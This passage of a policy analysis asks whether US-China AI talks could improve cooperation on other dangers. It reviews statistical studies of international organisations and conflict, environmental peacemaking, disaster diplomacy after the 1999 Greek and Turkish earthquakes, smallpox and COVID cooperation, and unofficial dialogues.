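AI talks could also do harm when nobody is withholding anything, because an easy agreement can take the place of a difficult one. Biden and Xi issued the Lima statement four months after China had suspended the nuclear consultations. The statement gave both presidents a nuclear result to announce without reopening the subject of their arsenals. If leaders need only one such result per summit, a sentence about AI reduces the pressure to negotiate anything harder. But China had shown so little interest in the consultations that they would probably have stayed suspended even without the statement.

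New bodies also compete with old ones for staff. In 1993 the legal scholar Edith Brown Weiss described "treaty congestion" in environmental law, in which governments had joined more agreements than they could properly staff. A small country that sends its only AI specialist to the new UN Dialogue and to WAICO, China's AI organisation, may have nobody left to work on biological weapons. The United States and China have more staff, but few people understand both AI and pathogens and can also discuss them with a rival government.

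Duplicate channels could confuse officials in an emergency. If an American AI system broke into a Chinese power grid, officials would have to decide whether to use the AI incident channel or a military line. Each government might wait for a call on a different channel.

But combining subjects can save effort. The September exchange on AI took place during trade consultations, as China Daily reported, so officials did not need a separate round of meetings. Evidence that AI is crowding out other subjects would be a cancelled biology meeting, a nuclear expert reassigned to AI, or a proposal that leaders dropped because they already had an AI announcement. No such case is known from the current talks.

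### Walls with doors in them

Compartmentalization creates a dilemma for anyone who hopes that AI talks will help with other dangers. Separating the talks from other issues can protect them from a quarrel over Taiwan, but it can also stop their benefits from spreading to those issues.

NASA presented the International Space Station as a guide to how rivals could learn to work together. Bianco found that after 2011 American astronauts' daily routines required almost no contact with Russian crew or equipment, and that flight controllers had learned to stay out of one another's way. He concluded that success in joint projects "often requires minimizing opportunities to work together", and that lessons from the station had little relevance to relations between countries. The partnership survived the invasion of Ukraine but did not prevent the invasion or save the New START arms control treaty.

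Governments may be able to keep issues partly separate by trying to block political threats while letting technical knowledge through, since the two travel by different routes. They could refuse to make the AI exchange conditional on chips or Taiwan, yet publish their testing methods for biologists and nuclear specialists to use. The agenda MacCarthy and Schonander propose already includes biological, chemical and nuclear misuse of AI, so experts from those fields would have a reason to attend.

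Some existing arrangements are already kept separate. Russia kept giving missile notices after it stopped participating in New START because a separate 1988 agreement required them. A duty to report AI incidents would similarly be safer in its own agreement than as a clause in a larger bargain. As in the model of pooled enforcement described earlier, a failure on one issue in such a bargain can end cooperation on all the others.

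The station has also had a small effect beyond its own operations. When the heads of the American and Russian space agencies met in July 2026, they discussed coordinating satellites to avoid collisions and considered common technical standards for future stations, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Both subjects are close to the work the agencies already shared and far removed from limits on warheads. Trump's wish for better relations with Putin may also have helped.

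Partly separating the issues would still allow methods, data and definitions to be shared between them. It would leave much less room for the package deals that bargaining theorists hope for, since those depend on making one issue conditional on another. It would also do little to spread trust between leaders, who would have to keep their other disputes out of the talks.

Both governments would have to keep the AI talks separate from their other disputes. Washington can promise not to use the talks to punish China, but it cannot stop Beijing from walking out. Beijing would be more likely to stay if leaving immediately harmed it. Russia had this kind of reason to stay in the space station partnership, because detaching its section would have cut off the electricity supplied by the American side.

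## Do shared institutions make states less likely to fight?

Political scientists have compared thousands of pairs of countries to see whether those that belong to more of the same international organisations fight each other less often. They compare many pairs because no one can observe how a single relationship, such as that between the United States and China, would have developed without its talks. These studies are the largest body of statistical evidence on whether cooperation changes a relationship as a whole. Most of the organisations have little to do with war, so if a telecommunications union made its members less likely to fight each other, that would be a clear case of carry-over.

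### Pairs of countries, year by year

Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that lasting peace would depend on representative government, trade and international law. Bruce Russett and John Oneal had found support for the first two before they studied international organisations. *The Third Leg of the Kantian Tripod for Peace* (Russett, Oneal and Davis, 1998) covers the years 1950 to 1985 and treats each pair of countries in each year as one observation, so France and West Germany in 1960 and in 1961 count as two observations.

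For each pair, they counted the organisations both countries belonged to and checked whether they had a *militarized dispute* the following year, which could be a government's threat or display of force as well as fighting. They kept only pairs with a realistic chance of fighting, meaning neighbours and pairs that included at least one of five major powers. This left almost 20,000 observations. The average pair shared 33 organisations, and the most closely connected pair shared 129.

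Russett and colleagues counted an organisation if it had at least three member states, a secretariat and more or less regular meetings. They weighted all organisations equally because they thought any ranking by importance would be arbitrary.

They then estimated how the risk of a dispute changed with the number of shared organisations, holding constant factors such as type of government, trade, economic growth, alliances, relative power and a common border. Two otherwise average neighbours had a 9.3 per cent risk of a dispute in any year. If they shared one standard deviation more organisations (about 17, according to the model's coefficients), the risk fell by 23 per cent, to 7.2 per cent. The risk was 35 per cent lower if both countries were fully democratic, and 38 per cent lower if they traded more and their trade was growing faster.

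A 23 per cent reduction is substantial, but it requires many shared organisations. In the same model, one more shared organisation would lower the risk only from 9.3 to about 9.2 per cent.

### Friendly countries join more organisations

The main problem with this research is that countries that already get on tend to join more organisations together, which can produce a large apparent effect even when the organisations do nothing. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of countries, half friendly and half hostile. Whatever organisations they belong to, friendly pairs have a 2 per cent risk of a dispute each year and hostile pairs have a 10 per cent risk. If most friendly pairs share many organisations and most hostile pairs share few, the pairs that share many will have fewer disputes on average.

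| | Friendly pairs | Hostile pairs | Disputes in a year | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many shared organisations | 400 | 100 | 8 + 10 = 18 | 3.6% |
| Few shared organisations | 100 | 400 | 2 + 40 = 42 | 8.4% |

A researcher who could tell which pairs were friendly would see that the organisations had no effect, because friendly pairs have a 2 per cent risk in both rows. But there is no direct measure of friendliness, and anyone who looked only at the last column would wrongly conclude that shared organisations cut the risk by more than half.

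The history of the United States and China has the same problem. Before 1971 the two countries shared no organisations, and they fought each other in Korea and confronted each other in two crises over Taiwan. Secret talks began a thaw in July 1971, the Beijing government took over China's seat at the United Nations that October, and the number of shared organisations grew. Relations were calmer afterwards. But both governments had turned to each other largely out of fear of the Soviet Union, which could explain the calm on its own.

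Russett and colleagues tried to deal with this by using alliances, trade and democracy as substitutes for friendliness in their model, but these are very rough. Greece and Turkey, for example, were NATO allies throughout most of the period and nearly went to war more than once. They also counted organisations in the year before the dispute, so the dispute itself could not have reduced the count. This doesn't help if the two countries were already hostile the year before, as the hostile pairs in the table would have been.

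Russett and colleagues also tested whether disputes affect shared membership. Pairs of states that had a dispute shared about two fewer organisations the next year, other things being equal. They took this as a sign that peace and shared membership reinforce each other, but hostility could also have caused both the dispute and the lack of shared organisations. When they tried to estimate the effects in both directions together, three statistical methods gave contradictory results, so they left the question for later work.

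The estimate can also be too low. Governments sometimes set up a joint body because they fear fighting, as the United States and China have partly done with AI. If pairs of states at high risk of conflict join more organisations for this reason, the organisations will seem to prevent less conflict than they do. Controlling for trade and democracy could also hide some of the benefit, because some organisations promote both. The true effect could therefore be larger than 23 per cent, much smaller, or zero.

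### How well the result has held up

By contrast, Russett had found in 1967 that pairs of states that shared more organisations had more conflicts. He and his colleagues later attributed this to geography, since neighbours share more organisations and have more to fight about. J. David Singer and Michael Wallace reported in 1970 that governments tended to create new organisations when wars ended, but found very little evidence that these organisations prevented the next war.

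Studies after 1998 also disagreed. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery report in *Power Positions* that when Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer controlled for how long each pair of states had been at peace, in a 2001 study, they found that shared membership went with *more* conflict. Russett confirmed this in a study with David Kinsella the next year. Yet when Russett and colleagues made a similar correction in 1998, their original result became stronger. The direction of the finding therefore depends heavily on choices about data and method.

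In *Disputes, democracies, and dependencies*, Ward, Siverson and Cao questioned the more basic assumption that each pair of states is a separate piece of evidence. When a coalition of more than thirty countries confronted Iraq in 1990 and 1991, for example, a table of pairs could record dozens of disputes, although the governments were all responding to the same invasion. Counting these disputes separately makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

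Once Ward and colleagues allowed for such connections and for geography, the measures of democracy, trade and shared organisations lost most of their statistical power. They also tested the earlier models' predictions on disputes that had not been used to build them, and concluded that the models fitted accidental patterns in the original data. This challenge is more serious than a disagreement over which countries to include, because nearly all the early results came from data on pairs of countries.

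### Which organisations might matter

One response, in Boehmer, Gartzke and Timothy Nordstrom's *Do Intergovernmental Organizations Promote Peace?* (2004), was to stop counting all organisations equally. They first controlled for how active each country was in diplomacy, measured by the number of diplomatic missions it sent or received, because active countries join more organisations and also have more interests to quarrel over. After this adjustment, shared membership had no significant connection with peace when all organisations were treated alike. The connection was stronger for organisations with a security mandate and strong institutions.

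The idea that strong organisations keep the peace is more plausible than the idea that every organisation helps, but selection is still a problem, because an organisation may be strong as a result of peace among its members. Governments are more willing to give an organisation real powers when they already expect to live in peace with the other members. The countries of western Europe, for example, accepted a common court after they had largely stopped preparing to fight one another.

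Pevehouse and Russett (2006), in *Democratic International Governmental Organizations Promote Peace*, acknowledged that the link between organisations and peace had proved less robust than the links for democracy and trade. They looked instead at organisations made up mostly of democracies, which they thought could make promises more believable, help members settle disputes, and change how members think about their interests. A study has to compare pairs of states that have similar governments but differ in the organisations they share to separate this effect from the peacefulness of democracies themselves. Even a convincing comparison would reveal little about an organisation whose main members were the United States and China.

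Organisations might also help end disputes that have already begun. Shannon, Morey and Boehmke's *The Influence of International Organizations on Militarized Dispute Initiation and Duration* found that, between 1950 and 2000, countries with more shared participation in organisations ended their disputes sooner. Organisations designed to help governments keep their promises shortened disputes, while those able to reduce gaps in information had no effect on their length.

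Shannon and colleagues corrected for which countries get into disputes. Countries that fight despite sharing many organisations may have an unusually serious quarrel, which would make the organisations seem less effective at ending disputes than they are. But the correction does not account for why countries join the organisations. Countries with a good relationship may still join more organisations and also end their disputes sooner.

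### A country's place in the network

Other scholars doubted that the number of organisations two countries share was the right measure. Research on schoolchildren had found that a child's position in a network of friendships helps explain bullying. Hafner-Burton and Montgomery borrowed methods from that research and applied the idea to countries and organisations from 1885 to 1992.

They grouped countries that had similar ties to everyone else. Two countries in the same group might not have close ties to each other, just as two pupils can have the same friends but barely speak. They also measured each country's *prestige*, meaning how strongly other countries were tied to it through shared organisations. Conflict was more likely when these groups were large and less likely when two countries differed greatly in prestige. Countries also tended to favour members of their own group.

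If this is right, joining another organisation can raise or lower the risk of conflict, depending on how it changes a country's position. The result on prestige is also discouraging for the United States and China. Both have extensive ties to other countries, so the gap in prestige between them is probably too small to deter a challenge.

A government has less control over its position in the network than over its own memberships, because its position also depends on what every other government joins. This makes it harder for two friendly governments to produce the whole pattern themselves. But friendly governments still form blocs, and members of a bloc will tend to have similar ties.

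*IGO membership, network convergence, and credible signaling in militarized disputes* (Kinne, 2013) also starts from the objection that a shared organisation always involves other members. It compares how similar two countries' memberships are in relation to relevant third countries. It finds fewer conflicts where memberships are more alike, and explains this partly by what governments signal when their memberships converge. A government that joins several organisations to which its rival's partners belong has more to lose from attacking the rival, because those partners could respond. Joining could therefore be what Kydd calls a costly signal.

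This changes how much selection matters, because peaceful governments should be more likely to join if membership works as a signal. The organisations would help by making good intentions visible, even if they did not improve them. But it is hard to tell from the statistics alone whether a signal prevented a war or the states were already friendly and no war was coming.

In *The networked peace*, Lupu and Greenhill studied clusters of countries that share relatively many organisations, and argued that counting shared organisations pair by pair misses the influence of these larger groups. *Multiplex communities and the emergence of international conflict* describes earlier work as finding that membership of such communities has a pacifying effect. Selection can occur here too, because the countries in a cluster may already have been on good terms.

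*Kantian fractionalization predicts the conflict propensity of the international system* (Cranmer, Menninga and Mucha, 2015) studies the world as a whole rather than pairs of states. It measures how easily the networks formed by trade, democracy and international organisations could break up into separate communities. A world of two blocs with many ties inside each and few between them would score high. Higher scores were associated with more conflict in later years. A UNC press release, *Study*, reports that the paper's model predicted worldwide conflict 13 per cent better than the standard model one year ahead, and 47 per cent better five and ten years ahead.

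Joint democracy added little or nothing to these predictions, although it had been one of the strongest results in the studies of pairs. Cranmer and colleagues claim only that the timing of changes in their measure is consistent with a causal effect. They are right to be cautious, because there is only one world to observe each year, and governments that expect a conflict may move into separate blocs years before it starts. The measure could then help predict conflict without being a cause of it.

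AI governance already has some of this division, with China in WAICO and the United States in the network of government testing institutes. If Cranmer and colleagues are right about the cause, adding members to each body separately could do more harm than good, and a body that included both countries would be more useful. But AI bodies are too small a part of the world's organisations for either choice to change the overall measure much.

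### What applies to a dialogue between two governments

The US-China AI dialogue would not have counted as an organisation in Russett and colleagues' study, because it has only two members and no secretariat. By their measure, ties between the two countries weakened when the United States left the World Health Organization, and the AI dialogue has done nothing to restore them.

The studies can still help show what a dialogue might do. Russett and colleagues list six ways organisations could reduce conflict: punishing rule-breakers, mediating, providing information, helping governments solve problems together, changing norms and building a shared identity. Mediation needs somebody who belongs to neither side. In 1967, for example, NATO's secretary-general, Manlio Brosio, helped mediate between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. The AI dialogue has nobody in that position, and neither government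 would accept punishment by the other.

The dialogue is better suited to providing information, through its planned incident channel, but Shannon and colleagues found no effect of information on how long disputes last. Their result doesn't rule out that information could prevent a dispute that would have begun with a misunderstanding. If a faulty AI system disrupted a Chinese port, a quick call from Washington might stop Beijing from treating the disruption as an attack. There is less reason to expect the channel to shorten a real dispute over Taiwan.

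A treaty that required both governments to report incidents and allow inspectors to check the reports would resemble the stronger organisations in Boehmer, Gartzke and Nordstrom's study. Governments would probably agree to it only if their relationship had already improved a good deal, which is the selection problem again. The evidence therefore gives little reason to expect the present dialogue to make the United States and China less likely to fight. It doesn't show that the dialogue is useless, because the data include almost nothing like it.

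### Fewer disputes and more cooperation

All these studies measure conflict, while supporters of the AI talks mostly hope for cooperation. Two countries can go decades without a militarized dispute and still never work together on anything, as many distant pairs do. They can also cooperate in one field during a serious confrontation, as the United States and Russia have done in space since the invasion of Ukraine. A lower risk of fighting is therefore poor evidence that two governments will share samples of a new virus or cut their emissions faster.

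The results are more relevant to nuclear danger. Any armed confrontation between the United States and China could escalate, so fewer confrontations would make nuclear war less likely, even if the two governments never agreed on warhead numbers or cooperated on nuclear weapons in any other way.

Fewer crises might also protect talks on other subjects, such as the climate talks that China suspended over Taiwan in 2022. But states would still need a reason to cooperate. The United States, for instance, did not decide to leave the climate convention because of a military dispute with China, and easing tensions over Taiwan would not reverse that decision.

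## Does working together on a technical problem improve relations elsewhere?

Rival states sometimes have to work together on a danger that neither can manage alone, such as a flooding river or an epidemic. These cases resemble the AI talks more closely than shared membership of dozens of organisations does, because in both, officials and specialists from governments that distrust each other work on one practical task.

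Supporters of joint technical work often cite two precedents. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed agreements on health, the environment, science and space in the same week as two on nuclear weapons, so the technical agreements can hardly have helped bring about the nuclear ones. The United States and China announced climate targets together in 2014 and joined the Paris Agreement together in 2016, but their partnership collapsed in 2017, when Trump decided to leave the agreement.

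### Shared rivers and better relations

In 2002 the political scientists Ken Conca and Geoffrey Dabelko proposed in *Environmental Peacemaking* that rivals could become less hostile by working together on shared environmental problems. Leaders who solve a problem together may come to trust each other and see that both can gain from cooperating, which could change how they approach the whole relationship. Scientists, campaigners and officials may also form networks across the border, so that relations depend less on the two governments.

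In *Environmental Peacemaking and Environmental Peacebuilding in International Politics*, Ide explains that environmental problems seem a good place to start cooperating because they cross borders, both sides can gain from solving them, and they lie outside high politics. AI risk also crosses borders, and both sides can gain from reducing it, but it does not lie outside high politics.

Scholars who studied individual cases disagreed, sometimes about the same case. El Salvador and Honduras, for example, had quarrelled over their border since the nineteenth century. They began protecting shared water together in the 1980s, and the conflict eased in the 1990s. Some analysts credit the environmental work, but the International Court of Justice's 1992 ruling on the border may have mattered more.

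Ide (2018), in *Does environmental peacemaking between states work?*, studied whether rival states were more likely to reconcile after making environmental agreements. He used 3,164 observations from 1946 to 2010, each covering one pair of rivals in one year. He counted agreements on shared water or nature conservation that set out concrete ways to cooperate. Most of these agreements had no more than four members. Rivals that made such an agreement were significantly more likely to reconcile in the next five years. Ide also compared 20 cases to see which combinations of circumstances were associated with success, and did six case studies.

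The agreements had no effect where reconciliation had not already begun. Even where they helped, they were usually not the main reason the rivals made peace. The finding is hard to interpret because governments that are already reconciling are also more likely to sign agreements.

Because agreements may exist only on paper, Ide and Detges (2018), in *International water cooperation and environmental peacemaking*, counted what governments did, such as exchanging scientific data or offering each other economic support over water. They studied pairs of states that shared a river basin between 1956 and 2006, and rated each pair's relations on a five-level scale: severe rivalry, lesser rivalry, negative peace (the absence of conflict), warm peace and security community. Pairs with more friendly contacts over water in the previous ten years were more likely to move up the scale. Among pairs in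 intense conflict, the connection was weaker and not statistically significant. Other changes seemed to matter more, such as the end of the Cold War or both countries becoming democracies.

The main weakness of this evidence is that cooperation on water may improve relations or may just indicate that governments already want to improve them, as Detges and Ide acknowledge in *International Water Cooperation Opens the Door to Peacemaking* (2019). Governments that want better relations would start with water because it is an easy subject to agree on. Detges and Ide suspect that both explanations are partly true.

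The best evidence that technical cooperation improves wider relations comes from Israel and Jordan. They were formally at war until 1994, but they had secretly coordinated over water and used this coordination to build trust during the 1980s. When their peace negotiations stalled on other subjects in the early 1990s, negotiators often turned to water to keep making progress. This is more convincing than a correlation because the negotiators deliberately drew on earlier cooperation while working on a harder problem. The cooperation still helped only once both governments wanted peace.

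Cooperation between Turkey and Syria spread to a more closely related subject. Their leaders decided to improve relations in the early 2000s and planned a joint "Friendship Dam" on the Orontes River. Work on flood prevention encouraged joint hydroelectric projects, much as the theory of functional spillover would predict. The cooperation broke down when Syria's civil war began in 2011.

The table compares the conditions Ide identified with the US-China AI talks at the end of November 2026.

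| Condition for success | The AI talks |
|---|---|
| No acute conflict | Met, unless a crisis breaks out over Taiwan |
| Reconciliation already under way | Partly met: the presidents have met three times in a year, but Washington keeps adding chip restrictions |
| Support from political leaders | Met in public |
| Stable politics in both countries | Mostly met, though the United States will elect a new president in 2028 |
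| A tradition of cooperation on the subject | Weak: one official meeting before 2026, and several years of unofficial dialogue |
| Close attention to the problem | Met |

On this evidence, the talks could help, but the thaw that makes this possible might improve nuclear or climate relations even without the talks. Any benefit might also not appear until after Trump has left office, since Ide found that effects were most likely five to ten years after official cooperation began.

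### Parks on borders and clauses in treaties

Some governments have created nature parks across disputed borders, partly in the hope of calming the dispute. Barquet, Lujala and Rød (2014), in *Transboundary conservation and militarized interstate disputes*, compared worldwide data on cross-border parks with data on threats and fighting between neighbours. The parks tended to appear between countries that had already had militarized disputes, which counts against the simplest selection argument, that only friendly neighbours create them. The study also found some evidence of more peaceful relations afterwards in Africa, the Middle East and Asia.

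But countries with a violent past may have made peace before creating a park. Hsiao (2019) argues in *Missing Peace* that the parks usually depend on existing peace to gain formal status and to keep going. Peru and Ecuador, the most famous example, fought over their border in 1995 and created adjoining protected areas as part of the settlement that ended the dispute in 1998. These areas may have made the settlement easier to accept, but as one of its terms rather than as earlier cooperation that had built trust.

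The largest recent study, Böhmelt and Bakaki's *Peace treaties' environmental provisions and conflict recurrence* (2026), examined 1,258 peace agreements from 1990 to 2020, including some that ended civil wars. Of these, 115 mentioned the environment. Fighting resumed after 85 of the 1,258 agreements. With other factors held constant, their model predicted a 6.7 per cent risk of renewed conflict without an environmental clause and 2.7 per cent with one.

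The evidence for this apparently large benefit is weaker than reported. The study's main table marks four estimates as significant at the 1 per cent level, but the standard errors printed beside them show that two are significant only at the 5 per cent level and two only at the 10 per cent level.

Böhmelt and Bakaki also tried to account for negotiators choosing which agreements get an environmental clause. This produced much larger effects, of 10 to 13 percentage points, which are hard to reconcile with only 85 failures. Even if all of these were among agreements without a clause, a 10-point effect would mean that at least 35 per cent of the agreements with a clause would have failed without it. A 13-point effect would raise this to 68 per cent.

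An environmental clause may also simply be a sign that negotiators settled most of what the two sides were fighting about. Longer texts are more likely to mention the environment, and comprehensive agreements tend to last longer. The study counts any reference to subjects as varied as pollution, epidemics and food security, and does not measure whether the parties kept their promises. It cannot show that former enemies learned to trust each other by managing a forest or a river together.

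### Two earthquakes in 1999

Earthquakes offer a better test than environmental agreements in one respect, because governments choose when to sign an agreement, but an earthquake can strike whether relations are improving or getting worse.

Ilan Kelman, who helped establish the study of *disaster diplomacy*, has examined whether disasters and the work of preventing them bring enemies together. According to E-International Relations' *Does Disaster Diplomacy Improve Inter-State Relations?*, he concluded in 2012 that they can support a diplomatic process that already has some basis, but do not create a new one. The Middle East Institute likewise reports that no case study has found a disaster creating a new diplomatic initiative. The cases include earthquakes, floods, droughts and vaccination campaigns.

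Greece and Turkey are the best-known case. They came close to war in 1996 over two uninhabited islets in the Aegean. On 17 August 1999 an earthquake near the Turkish city of Izmit killed more than 17,000 people, and on 7 September another killed 143 in Athens. Each country sent rescuers to the other. People queued to give blood, and some offered kidneys. A Greek newspaper declared "We all are Turks". Relations improved so quickly afterwards that many people assumed the earthquakes had caused the change.

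Ker-Lindsay (2000), in *Greek-Turkish rapprochement*, challenged this view by tracing the diplomacy that came before the disasters. The foreign ministers, George Papandreou and Ismail Cem, had exchanged letters in May and June and set up a working group on subjects such as tourism, the environment and organised crime. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, reported at the time that officials hoped agreements on minor issues would lead to others on more important ones. People now have much the same hope for the AI talks.

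Both governments had political reasons to begin. In February, Turkish agents had captured Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of a Kurdish armed group, after he left the Greek embassy in Kenya. *Eastern Mediterranean and Limits of Disaster Diplomacy in Greek-Turkish Relations* (Uzuner, 2025) explains that the affair discredited Greek hardliners and gave Papandreou room to try a different policy. Turkey wanted Greece to stop blocking its bid to become a candidate for European Union membership.

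The earthquakes still helped by making friendship popular, which gave the two ministers public support they had lacked. The talks sped up, and Greece supported Turkey's EU candidacy that December. *Greece-Turkey Disaster Diplomacy from Disaster Risk Reduction* reports that the two countries signed dozens of agreements over the next ten years, compared with 19 in all the years before 1999. Trade grew about sixfold between 1998 and 2008. When a Greek pilot died intercepting a Turkish military aircraft in 2006, the foreign ministers agreed not to let the incident damage relations.

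But agreement on minor issues did not lead to agreement on the major ones. In May 2010 the two prime ministers celebrated 21 new agreements, all in fields such as education, energy and tourism. They discussed their territorial disputes but made no significant progress on them.

Those disputes also held back cooperation on disasters. A tsunami warning system in the Aegean required both countries to share sea-level readings to work well, but neither put data from its automatic gauges online. An EU programme to improve conditions along the land border, including flood management, collapsed in 2006 after Turkey questioned the term "cross-border". The two governments announced a joint disaster response team within months of the earthquakes, but it did not hold its first live exercise, with 25 rescuers, until December 2010.

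Later earthquakes allow a rough comparison.

| Earthquake | Relations beforehand | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Izmit and Athens, 1999 | Improving, with talks under way | Faster talks and many agreements on minor issues |
| Turkey's Aegean coast, October 2020 | Getting worse over gas exploration | Condolences, then more exploration in disputed waters |
| South-eastern Turkey, February 2023 | Very tense | Greek aid and calmer relations, with the main disputes unresolved |

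After an earthquake in 2020, the Greek prime minister made a rare phone call to the Turkish president, and American officials welcomed a new round of earthquake diplomacy. Within days, Turkey extended the mission of a research ship at the centre of the two countries' gas dispute. Yildiz (2020), in *Disaster Diplomacy Will Not Reconcile Turkey and Greece*, argued that relations had not already been improving, so the goodwill had no progress to strengthen.

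The 2023 case fits Kelman's conclusion less well, because relations between Greece and Turkey had been so bad. But Turkey had already begun to repair relations with several other countries in the region, so it may have been looking for an opportunity to do the same with Greece. Uzuner concludes that disasters alone cannot create a positive agenda between governments.

India and Pakistan had a similar experience after an earthquake in Gujarat in January 2001. The Humanitarian Practice Network's *Disaster diplomacy in Aceh* describes the new peace initiatives that followed and the collapse of the Agra summit six months later. Diplomacy later restarted for other reasons and was already under way when the 2005 Kashmir earthquake helped it somewhat.

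A serious AI accident could affect relations between Washington and Beijing as an earthquake might. If it happened during a thaw, the two presidents might use public alarm to justify a stronger agreement. But unlike with an earthquake, each government could blame the other for the accident.

### Smallpox, SARS and COVID-19

The campaign against smallpox is probably the most successful technical project the United States and the Soviet Union shared. A Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed worldwide eradication to the WHO in 1958. An American doctor, D. A. Henderson, led the WHO's intensified campaign from 1967. The Soviet Union donated well over a billion doses of vaccine, while the United States provided money, staff and equipment. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977.

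The smallpox eradication campaign continued through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, so hostile governments can finish a difficult job together. There is much less evidence that the campaign improved their relations. Experts certified the end of smallpox in December 1979, the same month that Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan and ended what was left of détente.

Cooperating on smallpox did not make the Soviet Union honest about the disease. In 1971 it concealed an outbreak in the Kazakh city of Aralsk that some researchers later linked to a weapons test. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, said that his country had produced the virus as a weapon. Moscow was willing to donate vaccine for use abroad but not to disclose its own outbreak or weapons work. An AI incident channel would need governments to disclose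 problems of their own.

China also hid the early spread of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, in late 2002 and early 2003. After this became a scandal, Beijing dismissed its health minister and expanded its work with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The two countries trained Chinese epidemiologists and monitored influenza together. When a new strain of bird flu appeared in 2013, Chinese scientists promptly shared its genetic sequence and sent samples abroad. American and Chinese health workers helped fight Ebola in West Africa in 2014 and 2015.

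This cooperation failed in its hardest test, the Covid-19 outbreak. The heads of the US and Chinese disease control centres spoke by telephone in early January 2020, soon after the first reports of a new illness in Wuhan. The United States offered to send a team of experts, but China did not accept. Two Americans entered China in February as members of a WHO mission. By March, Trump was calling the disease the "Chinese virus", and a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan.

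Both governments had already let much of the partnership decline, so it doesn't necessarily follow that 17 years of trust had counted for nothing. Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC's staff in Beijing had fallen from about 47 to about 14 since January 2017. An American epidemiologist who worked inside China's disease control agency had left in July 2019, and nobody had replaced her. The two governments had also been fighting a trade war since 2018.

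Nobody can know whether a full team in Beijing would have learned more in those first weeks. But the individual scientists still had contacts and were willing to talk, and this was not enough once Chinese leaders wanted to control the information. Trust built over one disease could not secure openness about the next, so there is little reason to expect that trust built over AI would make a government more open about a pathogen. Working relationships may still help at lower levels, as they did in 2013, when the wider relationship was better and the outbreak was less embarrassing.

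### Cooperation in the laboratory

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence better than historical cases can, because researchers decide who cooperates first. Several experiments have tested whether people carry behaviour from one game into another. In the earlier experiments on pooled enforcement, by contrast, players could use one game to punish cheating in the other.

Jenna Bednar and her colleagues had people play two different games at the same time, each with a different partner. Partners in one game could not punish or reward what happened in the other, but the combination of games still affected how people played. Habits tended to pass from games where most people settled into a predictable pattern to games where behaviour was more varied. This suggests that people who find a rule that works in a clear situation also use it in a confusing one. The rule need not be cooperative,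 so selfish habits can spread in the same way.

Timothy Cason, Anya Savikhin and Roman Sheremeta studied groups whose members each chose how much effort to make. Everyone's earnings depended on the group's median effort in an easier game and on the lowest effort in a harder one, where one cautious person could lower everyone's earnings. Groups that had first succeeded in the easier game did better in the harder one. The benefit was smaller but remained when people moved to new groups. Failure in the harder game did not damage later play in the easier one.

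This is the most encouraging laboratory result for anyone who wants to begin with easy subjects. But nobody in these games could gain by exploiting the others' effort. The players only had to be confident that everyone else would try. An agreement to answer an emergency line promptly is similar, since both governments lose if a warning goes unheard, but a government might gain by cheating on an agreement to limit missiles.

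Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which a player can gain by cheating. Some played games that usually lasted several rounds, which made cooperation worthwhile, while others played games that usually ended after one round. Everyone then played single games with strangers. People who had played the longer games were more generous and trusting, and more willing to punish selfishness, even though they no longer had a selfish reason to cooperate.

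The effect came mainly from people who tended to rely on intuition. Those who stopped to think were more likely to notice that the situation had changed. Governments usually make decisions about nuclear weapons after long analysis by officials whose job is to notice such differences, so habits formed in AI talks should influence those decisions less.

The players, like those in the experiments on pooled enforcement, were mostly volunteers with little at stake. They also moved to the next game within minutes and made every decision themselves. In Washington and Beijing, the people who test AI models usually do not negotiate about warheads or viruses, so a habit learned in one set of talks would have to spread to people in other ministries. Officials can also lose their jobs for trusting a rival too readily, and no experiment of this kind imposes a comparable penalty.

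## Do unofficial dialogues reach official policy?

Private experts can be franker with a rival than officials can, because their words don't commit their government. For the same reason, their talks change policy only if someone in government takes up the results. Scholars call this *transfer*. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Çuhadar, 2023) uses the term for the ways a dialogue's effects spread from its participants to other groups and to policy.

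An unofficial dialogue on AI can influence the official AI talks only if its participants or ideas reach the officials involved. To help with nuclear weapons or pandemics, they would also have to reach the officials who work on those subjects.

### Routes into government

Unofficial dialogues reach official policy most directly when a participant takes a government job. Kaye (2007), in RAND's *Talking to the Enemy*, gives the example of a Pakistani general who took part in several Track II dialogues, published a book in favour of security cooperation and became ambassador to the United States. Officials can also borrow ideas or drafts from the dialogues. Kaye reports that Track II concepts influenced parts of the peace treaty between Israel and Jordan.

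Participants can brief officials themselves, or a mediator can do it for them. Esra Çuhadar found that American mediators were important in carrying ideas from private workshops into Israeli-Palestinian negotiations.

Governments can also let outsiders test an idea before any official has to defend it. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue with Tsinghua University, told Brookings that this gives governments "total deniability". He added that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion or a fifty-page study of each question.

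USIP's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* advises that unofficial talks work best when they have some connection to the formal policy process. But Herman Kraft, who studied such talks, pointed out a drawback of closeness to government. Well-connected participants hear more and have more influence, but they are less willing to criticise official thinking, so a dialogue with excellent access can fail to produce new ideas.

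### What the studies cover, and who wrote them

*Paving the Way* (Fisher, 2005) compared nine conflicts, from Indonesia and Malaysia in the 1960s to Peru and Ecuador in the 1990s, and found that unofficial workshops often helped official peacemaking, especially before formal negotiations began. But Fisher had set out to collect the strongest evidence of successful transfer, so the book cannot show how often transfer happens. *Assessing the Contingency Model of Third-Party Intervention in Successful Cases of Prenegotiation* (Fisher, 2007) examined five cases, again all successes. Even among these, the order of official and unofficial efforts varied too much to fit his model strictly.

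Some chapters in *Paving the Way* are by people who ran the dialogues they describe. Herbert Kelman wrote about Israeli-Palestinian workshops he had organised, and Harold Saunders about a dialogue in Tajikistan he had helped to lead. Organisers know better than anyone what happened at the meetings, but their reputations and funding depend on the meetings having mattered. Few of them write books about meetings that had no effect.

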